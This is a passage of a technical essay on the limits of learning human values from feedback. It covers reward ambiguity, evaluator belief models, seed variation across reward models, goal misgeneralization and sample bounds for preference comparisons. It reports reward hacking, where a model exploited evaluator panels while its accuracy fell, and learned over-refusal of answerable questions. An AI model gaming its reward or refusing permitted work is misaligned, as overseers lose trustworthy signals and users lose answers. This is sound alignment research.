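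Degenerate pairs are short because a short program can build them from the policy. Applying the simplest compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If these steps add at most c bits, every degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. Reversing both signs also takes only a short program, so the intended pair and its opposite differ in length by at most c bits.

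These theorems hold only for programming languages in which the steps are short. One could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

Their remaining claim, that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture, and they call their arguments for it "mostly qualitative". A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky asked people what was rational in a well-known choice puzzle, the answers differed, and some people changed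 their minds after hearing an argument. An account of a person's values would therefore depend partly on who wrote it and when, and the person's behaviour does not contain that information. Centuries of work on human rationality have also not produced a simple method for reading values off behaviour.

The conjecture could still be false. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing the person's goals and characteristic errors. Extracting the intended pair from that program would then take little extra code, so the intended pair would be about as short as the degenerate ones. The length of the search for a method is only weak evidence against this possibility, since simple laws can be hard to find.

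A difference of c bits can also matter a great deal, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the intended pair were 10 bits shorter than its opposite, the prior would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. But the theorem does not determine which is shorter, and that may depend on whether "maximise" or "minimise" is easier to write in the chosen language. Simplicity could therefore break the symmetry, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the intended values.

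Penalising long running times as well as long programs does not help. The pair with zero reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to the other degenerate pairs by giving planners access to the reward function's code.

### Assuming that people usually judge well

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that learners cannot derive from behaviour. They infer that people already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

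Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions. In both cases they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which does not by itself exclude the opposite pair. They then added either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward function in some tasks. Either addition rules out a planner that minimises reward, the first because such a planner is far from optimal and the second because it would be easy to recognise wherever the reward is known.

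Shah and colleagues ran experiments with simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned optimally, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network learned a planner and the reward functions together from 8,000 demonstrations. To build in the assumption that people plan nearly optimally, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. Acting on the rewards inferred this way earned 86.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 2.6% without the initial training.

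The network without the initial training nevertheless predicted behaviour better. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the network with the training. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the nearly useless rewards.

Knowing the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations raised the average to 89.5%. Training the network on the standard model, in which a person's only errors are random, gave 79.7%. For the optimal demonstrator, however, learning the planner did worse than using an exact model. Rewards inferred with the exact model earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network given the known rewards. The simulated people were also mostly good at their tasks, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work with people who often judge badly.

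A developer could instead assume that people's mistakes fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this case and finds that, in general, the developer can learn only which action the person prefers in each state. Ranking the other actions requires a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality. The paper notes that a person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly to fit that model.

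*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when mistakes come from false beliefs about the consequences of actions, those beliefs are easier to infer if the reward is known. For a player serving in a game, for instance, a researcher can reasonably set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Open-ended conversation with a language model has no such obvious reward.

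### Evidence about how people decide

Knowing how a person reached a decision can help distinguish between explanations that fit the decision equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand of Bob's could beat hers, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards.

Alice may want to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. If she wants money, she might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call because it is above one half. If she wants to lose, she might estimate that chance from Bob's confidence and call because it is below one half. The two reward functions are exact opposites and the action is the same, but the calculations use different inputs. An observer who could see which calculation took place would learn what Alice wanted.

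That observer would also have to know what the quantities in the calculation mean. Variable names hint at this in a computer program, but a brain has no such labels. Neuroscience might show which signals respond to the cards and which to Bob's manner, but someone would still have to decide which signals count as wanting something.

Psychology offers less direct evidence. Shah and colleagues point to work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman that builds particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, into the model of the person. If people generally underestimate how long tasks take, a learner has reason to treat the student's missed deadline as a mistake. But a learner that assumed the wrong bias, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

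### Using several kinds of feedback

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of feedback can reduce ambiguity when the rule behind each is known. When the rules are unknown, each kind adds its own unknown errors. Choices, ratings and spoken explanations are all behaviour, so a planner that just returns the observed policy fits them all.

An assumption about how the kinds of feedback are related helps identify what the rater values. Suppose the rater picks the flattering response at first glance but the accurate one after checking a source. The change shows that checking made a difference. To conclude that the rater values accuracy, we must also assume that judgements made after checking are more reliable. That is plausible, but the two choices cannot establish it.

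An experiment can sometimes separate the preferences and the bias that together shape a person's actions. In the setting of *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), passive observation never separates them, however long it continues. If the bias depends on the person's beliefs, as confirmation bias does, a block of trials with all rewards set to zero makes the preferences identifiable. This result relies on a specific model of the bias, so it assumes the researcher already knows the planner's general form.

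### Modelling what the evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies evaluators whose mistakes come from false beliefs about what an AI system did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as evidence that they valued grasping.

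In the model, λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present in a trajectory ξ, and the evaluator gives each feature a weight. The intended return G(ξ) is the weighted sum of the features. But the evaluator sees only an observation o and believes that its features are ε(o), so the feedback is the weighted sum of those believed features. Lang and Forré first assume that the developer knows λ and ε and has exact feedback on every observation. Only the weights R are unknown:

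G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ and feedback(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

The developer cannot detect a change v in the weights from the feedback if ⟨ε(o), v⟩ = 0 for every observation o. The developer can recover the intended return if and only if every such change that prior knowledge allows also gives ⟨λ(ξ), v⟩ = 0 for every possible trajectory ξ. As with the perceptron, recovery depends on which directions the examples span. It is possible if each λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the believed feature lists ε(o), and this condition is also necessary if the developer has no prior knowledge about the weights.

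In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator of computer code cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece of code is valid but has a vulnerability that she misses. If she never notices a vulnerability in anything she evaluates, her feedback doesn't constrain the weight she gives to vulnerabilities at all, so a learner could conclude that she likes them.

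The problem disappears if she notices a vulnerability in one other piece of valid code. Suppose she scores the first piece 1 and the second −4. A developer who knows what she noticed can infer a weight of 1 for validity and −5 for vulnerabilities, then correct the first score to −4. A developer who ignored her beliefs would see two pieces of code with the same features and contradictory scores. The evaluator can therefore be wrong about individual cases, as long as she sometimes recognises each kind of problem. If she rarely does, the developer may need many labels.

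Developers seldom know an evaluator's beliefs this precisely. Lang and Forré prove that they can use a broader model instead, provided it can represent every combination of intended return function and feedback that the true model can. The broader model may leave more ambiguity, but if it leaves none, the return function it recovers is the intended one.

Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, whose internal activations would represent what happened. The same network, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version of it, would represent what the evaluator believes. The developer would fit the weights to the activations representing the evaluator's beliefs, then apply them to those representing what happened. Lang and Forré call the simulation of human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they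 report no experiments. A network may imitate what people say without representing things as people do, though Lang and Forré cite work by Binz and colleagues in which a network trained to predict human choices also developed representations that could predict brain activity.

### When a symmetry helps

Knowing a symmetry of the evaluator's values can make her feedback sufficient when it otherwise would not be. Lang and Forré describe a two-by-two grid with a robot hand and a button. The evaluator wants the hand to press when it is on the button. She watches from below, so she can see the columns of the hand and the button but not their rows.

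The hand and the button can be arranged in 16 ways. If the developer knows that only presses can earn a reward, but not which presses, there are 16 unknown rewards, one for pressing in each arrangement. An arrangement and its upside-down mirror image look the same from below, and the evaluator considers them equally likely. Adding 1 to the reward for pressing in one and subtracting 1 in the other therefore leaves all of her feedback unchanged.

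Suppose the developer also knows that the evaluator does not care about the scene's orientation. Arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other must then have the same reward, which leaves only three unknown rewards, for pressing with the hand on the button, beside it, or diagonally across from it. In one observation, every press must have been from the diagonal position, so her feedback on that observation determines that reward. A second observation adds only presses from beside the button, and a third adds presses on it, so the other two rewards follow in turn.

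The upside-down reflection is a symmetry of what the evaluator sees, so she cannot tell two arrangements apart. It is also a symmetry of her values, so the difference does not matter to her. The perceptron's rotation symmetry was a disadvantage because the target did not share it, and the reflection carries the same risk if the developer is wrong about her values. If she disliked presses in the top row, perhaps because something fragile was there, a reward function with the assumed symmetry could fit all her feedback and still miss the objection.

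## What underspecified training pipelines show, and what they do not

Each source of ambiguity so far could be described exactly, such as a rotation of the inputs or a reversal of both planner and reward. Developers more often encounter ambiguity when they train the same model twice and change only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Both copies do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently on unusual inputs. The third view of what limits learning from feedback is that most practical ambiguity is of this kind, and that developers can learn more about it from measurement than from group theory.

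### Retraining with a new seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline selects models only by that performance, arbitrary details of training determine which one it returns.

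They distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong feature. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so this kind of failure should recur in every well-trained copy, whereas underspecification makes the copies differ.

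D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The pairs β = 1.3, D = 1 and β = 0.4, D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3. But the first outbreak peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

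Nobody can list the equally good solutions of a deep network in this way, so they retrained networks with new seeds and compared the copies. They first checked that the copies performed equally well on ordinary held-out data. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test does not cover, and checked whether the results varied widely between copies, whether ordinary accuracy predicted the variation, and whether the variation was more than sampling noise.

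In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Thirty copies of a larger network, which shared a pretrained starting point and differed only in fine-tuning, showed the same pattern. The standard deviation of their accuracy rose from 0.1 points on ordinary images to 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

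In the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT on general text five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 copies had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured the correlation between each copy's tendency to link a profession with "he" or "she" and the actual share of women in that profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Copies that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so the pretraining seed had effects that fine-tuning did not remove.

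Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy within particular skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four types analysed. Comparing copies trained with different seeds can also miss differences, because a few dozen seeds produce only some of the solutions a pipeline might return.

### Reward models under optimisation

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a similar test on reward models. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times on the same human comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

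The reward models diverged when choosing among many new responses. Given 64 candidate summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 26% of the time if they did not. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time. These figures may overstate the disagreement, because several of the 64 candidates could be almost equally good.

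The scores show more directly how much the choice depended on the particular reward model. A single random summary scored 0.67 on average. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its own picks at 2.88 on average, while reward models from other pretraining runs scored the same picks at 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared under differently pretrained models. To make scores comparable across models, Eisenstein and colleagues had added a small penalty that kept each pair's total score near zero, because comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt.

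As a language model was trained with reinforcement learning against one reward model, its responses became less and less like those in the comparison data, and pairs of reward models agreed less about how to rank them. Agreement fell more when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak.

Averaging several reward models should help if their mistakes differ. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with two kinds of ensembles of five. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to an ordinary one from the original language model.

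| Reward used to select the response | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more, as one would expect if some of the reward models' mistakes come from pretraining. However, the larger reward model had trained on the same comparisons and may have shared some of those mistakes. A separate language model that had not seen the comparisons also preferred the ensembles' choices, but by its judgments, continued reinforcement learning made responses worse in more cases.

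No ensemble removed the mistakes that all its members shared. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparison data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the language model towards responses far from the comparison data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

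### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In more recent experiments, changing only the seed had a small effect on a reward model's overall score and a larger one on particular abilities. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports results for five seeds on RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. The overall score varied by about 0.011, but the score on a subset of questions with several equally good answers varied by 0.072. Across five training runs with the same seed, the subset score varied by only 0.008, so most of its variation came from the seed rather than the hardware.

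In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. These differences are hard to interpret because raw scores may differ only by a constant that depends on the prompt.

Changing the base model, the language model from which a reward model starts, has more systematic effects. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, whichever preference data they were trained on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested for differences in values by having reward models score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing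 ever. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of reward models, one on each base, with the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially. That amount did not close the gap between either model and one built on a third base, Qwen. Two reward models from another group still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved abilities of the base model.

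One-word answers cover only a small part of what a reward model judges, and the trained pairs had 2 and 3 billion parameters. But the difference between the underlying language models generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters, so there is little sign that scale removes it.

Similar accuracy also does not guarantee similar results when a language model trains on the reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the correlation was negative when accuracy was measured on RewardBench 2. Such findings do not always mean the reward models learned different values. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a more accurate reward model can train a language model more slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses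 the language model currently produces. Differences between the trained language models therefore reflect both disagreement between reward models about what is good and differences in training speed.

### Two goals that coincide in training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give a well-known example of training data that did not separate two targets. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

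This differs from the skin-cancer classifier, because an agent that sought the coin would have done just as well in training. It also differs from the BERT experiments, because Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several training runs with different seeds. They suggest that learners tend to adopt goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, and moving right appears to be easier than recognising a coin.

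### Whether the solutions form an orbit

If a symmetry of the learner exchanged the coin goal and the rightward goal and left the training data unchanged, then by the basic lemma the agents would have been equally likely to learn either goal. They consistently learned the rightward goal, which is evidence against such a symmetry. The training data did not distinguish the two goals, and the learner was already strongly biased toward one of them.

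Other training setups may have something close to a symmetry. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simple maze, including 100 that learned to reach a yellow line on a black background. A computer image represents yellow as equal amounts of red and green, so these agents could detect the line through either colour channel. When they had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. A learner that treated the two channels alike would produce this pattern.

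But the split was not perfectly symmetric. Agents that preferred the red line had lost some skill at the maze, unlike those that preferred the green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the walls or of the agent's own figure may be responsible. With textured backgrounds, most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line. Even an exactly even split would not prove that a symmetry produced it, since two unrelated solutions can happen to be equally easy to find.

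The epidemic model has a near-symmetry in its early data, because adding the same amount to β and to 1/D leaves the early infection counts almost unchanged. Later data break this near-symmetry as fewer people remain uninfected. The fitting procedure does not have the symmetry, because its answer depends on the starting value of D. For the BERT models and the reward models, nobody has identified a transformation that turns one copy into another.

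One exact symmetry does exist in almost every neural network, but it has no bearing on these results. A network with one hidden layer computes a sum such as

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x),

where each term is the contribution of one hidden unit and φ is a fixed function. Exchanging two units, together with all their weights, only reorders the sum. With 100 distinct units, more than 10^157 settings of the weights compute the same function. D'Amour and colleagues mention different weight configurations in their informal definition of underspecification, but their experiments compare what the models output. Reordered copies give the same output on every input, including those in a stress test, so they cannot explain any difference between seeds, and no label is necessary to choose between them. The permutations in the earlier bounds acted on the input features, which generally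 does change the function.

### How many labels would separate the solutions

Variation between seeds does not show how much feedback would remove it. The counting argument gave a minimum number of answers for an orbit, but models that fit the same data may not form an orbit. If 25 reward models disagree, five well-chosen yes-or-no answers might be enough to single one out, since 2^5 is 32. But the intended model may not be among the 25, and the experiment does not show how many other solutions the pipeline could have returned.

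In the cases researchers have measured, the amount of added data needed depended heavily on which data they added. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure. In a replication by *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of each level found the coin wherever it was.

But data that distinguish two goals do not always work so quickly. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. When the region is small, an agent that aims for the corner still often finds the cheese, so pursuing the wrong goal still earns a good deal of reward.

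Separating the goals may not require new labels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by training further on levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information from those levels. The agent's algorithm was designed for such cases, so part of the missing information came from its designers. Choosing better questions also helps. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies which features a robot's demonstrations left undetermined, then asks people to compare movements that differ in those features. In simulations and a user study, this recovered the true reward faster than standard methods of choosing questions.

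The experiments of Christian and colleagues used 100,000 comparisons, but they do not establish a minimum either. The comparisons came from general-purpose datasets that were not designed to separate achievement from relationships. A smaller set designed for that purpose might have worked as well, though nobody has tested this.

### When every run agrees

A developer cannot safely conclude from low variation between seeds that the feedback has determined the target. The CoinRun agents learned the same wrong goal, and the reward models shared the mistake of favouring lists. In such cases, testing more seeds would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

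Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the evaluators share. They write each evaluator's score as the response's true quality plus that evaluator's error. Adding any amount h to a response's quality and subtracting h from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Suppose two reward models both give response A a 7 and response B a 5. Both models may be right that A is better, or A may deserve only a 4 and both models may overrate it by 3.

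This ambiguity is an exact invariance, so the mathematics of symmetry does apply here, though to the evaluators' scores and not to the training procedure. It also limits how much an ensemble can help. If J evaluators have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ).

If evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five evaluators reduces the error variance to 60% of a single evaluator's, and adding more cannot reduce it below 50%. Disagreement between evaluators reflects only the errors they do not share.

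Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two collections of test questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection and 60% on the other, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models made more similar errors, so agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence that their answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

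Training against a group of evaluators can amplify what they have in common. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve arithmetic problems with only the verdicts of several other models as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the answer was wrong. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), language-model judges rated a certain kind of correct answer as doubtful, and the model trained on their verdicts learned to refuse questions with such answers even though it had the knowledge to answer them. Using a panel of judges did not prevent this.

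Models that give the same answers can also differ in ways that matter later. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) considers models that make the same prediction for an input while apparently relying on different features of it. Two such reward models would look identical until they scored a response in which those features conflicted.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires either further assumptions or a measure of quality from outside the group. They recommend using two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge, so that their errors are unlikely to coincide. Although a program can check arithmetic, none can check whether a reward model has the intended values. For values, the outside measure is usually more human judgement, which may contain the same mistakes as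 the comparisons used to train the reward models.

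## Whether the sample bounds carry over to preference comparisons

The bounds for perceptrons and neural networks are stated in labelled examples, each pairing one input with its correct label. Reward models learn mostly from comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses and picks one. If the bounds held only for labelled examples, the claim that a learner's symmetry increases the human feedback it needs would lose most of its practical interest. Several of the bounds carry over to reward models that are linear in some set of features. No single published theorem states the whole argument, so the derivation below combines published results as an illustration.

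### A comparison as a labelled example

Let φ(y) be a list of d numbers describing response y to some prompt, and let the reward be the weighted sum w·φ(y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers y to y′ with probability σ(w·φ(y) − w·φ(y′)), which equals

σ(w·z), where z = φ(y) − φ(y′).

The rater's answer depends on the two responses only through their feature difference, z = φ(y) − φ(y′). A comparison is therefore one labelled example with input z and label +1 if the rater chose y or −1 if the rater chose y′. A rater who never makes mistakes gives the sign of w·z as the label. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the same reduction for whole trajectories, replacing φ(y) with the discounted sum of each trajectory's features.

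These examples have no threshold, because a constant added to every reward cancels, so the boundary between the two labels always passes through z = 0. Ng's lower bound for rotation-invariant learners uses targets that compare one feature with an adjustable threshold, so it does not apply directly, but the proof is not hard to adapt. It depends on the largest number of suitably placed points that linear classifiers can label in every possible way. That number is d + 1 with a free threshold and d without one, so the bound still grows in proportion to d.

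Two of the tasks that are hard for rotation-equivariant neural networks carry over to preference comparisons unchanged. In one, each input has a single nonzero coordinate, and the sign of that coordinate is the label. This corresponds to comparing two responses that differ in one attribute, where the rater prefers the response with more of it. The sign depends only on which response came first. The result of Li and colleagues then implies that a rotation-equivariant learner with fewer than d/2 random comparisons is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

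In the Hadamard task, each input is a row of +1s and −1s, and one column supplies the labels. A row can represent a preference comparison if each entry shows which of the two responses has a given attribute. Each attribute is then present in exactly one response, and the rater cares about a single attribute. The proof by Warmuth and colleagues multiplies each row and its label by the same random sign. Swapping the two responses turns the row z into −z and reverses the label, so showing them in random order has the same effect.

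### A new reward head on frozen features

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a "head" that turns the network's internal features into one score. In the cheapest version they freeze the rest of the network and train only a linear head. The features φ then stay fixed, and only w changes. Gradient descent on the logistic loss with an L2 penalty makes the update

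w ← w + η Σ (c_i − σ(w·z_i)) z_i − ηλw,

where c_i is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The earlier argument about gradient descent on rotated inputs applies here too. If the features and the starting weights rotate together, every w·z_i stays the same, so the weights stay rotated with the features after every step. A head trained from zero or Gaussian starting weights is therefore an equivariant learner under rotations of the feature space. Finding the exact solution to the L2-penalised problem is also equivariant, because rotation does not change the length of w.

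The argument does not depend on how the network acquired these features, because pretraining can influence the head only through the vectors z. Pretraining may have given truthfulness its own direction in feature space, but the head has no built-in bias toward that direction over any other.

The same reasoning applies to a small fully connected network in place of the linear head, if it is trained by plain gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights. *ActiveUltraFeedback* puts several small fully connected networks on one frozen language model. Adam or an L1 penalty would break the rotation symmetry, as before. The argument does not cover training the language model too, because that changes φ.

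### When the features are far from spherical

The head is equivariant for any features, but most of the lower bounds also require inputs with no preferred direction. In preference comparisons, the inputs are feature differences, which may vary far more in some directions than in others.

In an extreme case, a network might have 4,096 features while all the feature differences lie in a 64-dimensional subspace. If each pair of responses differs along one of 64 perpendicular directions, an error of a quarter is guaranteed only with fewer than 32 comparisons. With 4,096 such directions, it would be guaranteed with fewer than 2,048. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, find the same dependence for all types of learner. Their lower bound for sparse targets grows with the number of independent directions in the data, not the number of features.

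More often, the differences vary in every direction but by unequal amounts. Gradient descent from zero then learns fastest along the directions of greatest variation. This helps if raters judge by attributes that differ a lot between responses, and hurts if they judge by something subtle. Unequal variation alone is not enough to help a rotation-invariant learner. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* points out that its argument still applies to inputs with unequal variation, provided the directions of greatest variation are random relative to the target. A frozen network therefore helps this kind of head only to the extent that the attributes people care about produce large differences in its features.

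### An example with 4,096 features

Language models with several billion parameters often have 4,096 features in their last layer. Suppose the comparisons are the rows of a Hadamard table of that size, the rater makes no mistakes, and one attribute determines every answer. After k comparisons, the squared loss of any rotation-invariant learner, averaged over the table, is at least 1 − k/d. Always answering "undecided" gives a loss of 1. With 1,024 comparisons the bound is

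1 − 1,024/4,096 = 0.75.

The average includes the 1,024 comparisons the learner has seen. On the other 3,072, the learner does no better than chance. Warmuth and colleagues note that the proof works for any loss function where hedging between two equally likely labels gives a positive expected loss. For the error rate, that expected loss is one half, so the learner gets at least 37.5% of all 4,096 comparisons wrong on average.

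A learner can do far better with the same table if it knows that exactly one attribute matters and that raters want more of it. In the standard construction of a Hadamard table, some set of 12 rows gives every column a different pattern of signs, since 2^12 = 4,096. The rater's answers on those 12 rows match the pattern of the attribute that matters, so they identify it. By the counting argument, 11 answers could not be enough.

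Random rows work almost as well. Any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows, so each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong attributes. After 20 comparisons, the chance that any wrong attribute survives is below 0.4%. Twenty comparisons contain enough information to find the target, while a rotation-invariant head given 1,024 still does no better than chance on new comparisons. The sparse learner has this advantage only because it assumes that a single attribute matters, and it would fail if raters weighed several.

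Yao and colleagues extend the comparison to noisy answers and any number of relevant attributes. They measure the average squared error in the predicted reward difference between two responses. If w can be any vector of bounded length, the best achievable error after n comparisons is of order d/n. If at most k weights are nonzero, the best achievable error is of order k log(d/k)/n. With 4,096 features and five relevant ones, d is about 120 times k log(d/k), though the two rates have different constants.

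These rates describe the best possible learner and assume no symmetry, but they can be combined with a symmetry assumption. When the feature differences are spread evenly over all directions, a rotation-equivariant head has the same error for every w of a given length. Its error on a one-attribute target is therefore of order d/n, the same as on the hardest target of that length.

The gain on real comparisons was much smaller. Yao and colleagues trained linear heads on a frozen Llama model with 2,048 features, and adding an L1 penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3%. The penalised head used about 4.5% of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200, so it had not converged to a small fixed set. When they trained the whole network instead, the penalty added 0.9%. Their baseline had no penalty, so an L2 penalty, which preserves the rotation symmetry, might have produced part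 of the same improvement. People's preferences may not be very sparse in this model's coordinates, or its features may be far from spherical, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

### What a noisy answer is worth

Real raters sometimes pick the worse response. If an answer is right with probability q, it provides at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information about the correct answer. At q = 0.75 this is 0.189 bits. Finding one attribute among 4,096 takes 12 bits, so it takes about 12/0.189, or 64, answers.

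| How often the rater is right | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed to find one attribute in 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 12 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 23 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 64 |
| 60% | 0.029 | about 410 |
| 51% | 0.0003 | about 41,600 |

When a rater's accuracy is near 50%, the information per answer falls with the square of the rater's advantage over chance, so halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. The figures in the last column are approximate minimums for near-certain identification, and simple methods need more. At q = 0.75, for example, asking each of the 12 questions 57 times and taking the majority uses 684 answers. By a standard bound, the chance of any mistake is then below 1%. That calculation assumes that errors are independent, and repeating a question doesn't help if raters make the same mistake every time they see it.

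### Chosen questions and random ones

Other lower bounds for preference learning hold without any assumption about the learner's symmetry. They come from counting the possible answers, as in the orbit argument, but over a different set of possibilities. In the Hadamard example, choosing the questions reduced their number only from about 20 to 12, but the reduction can be much larger in other cases.

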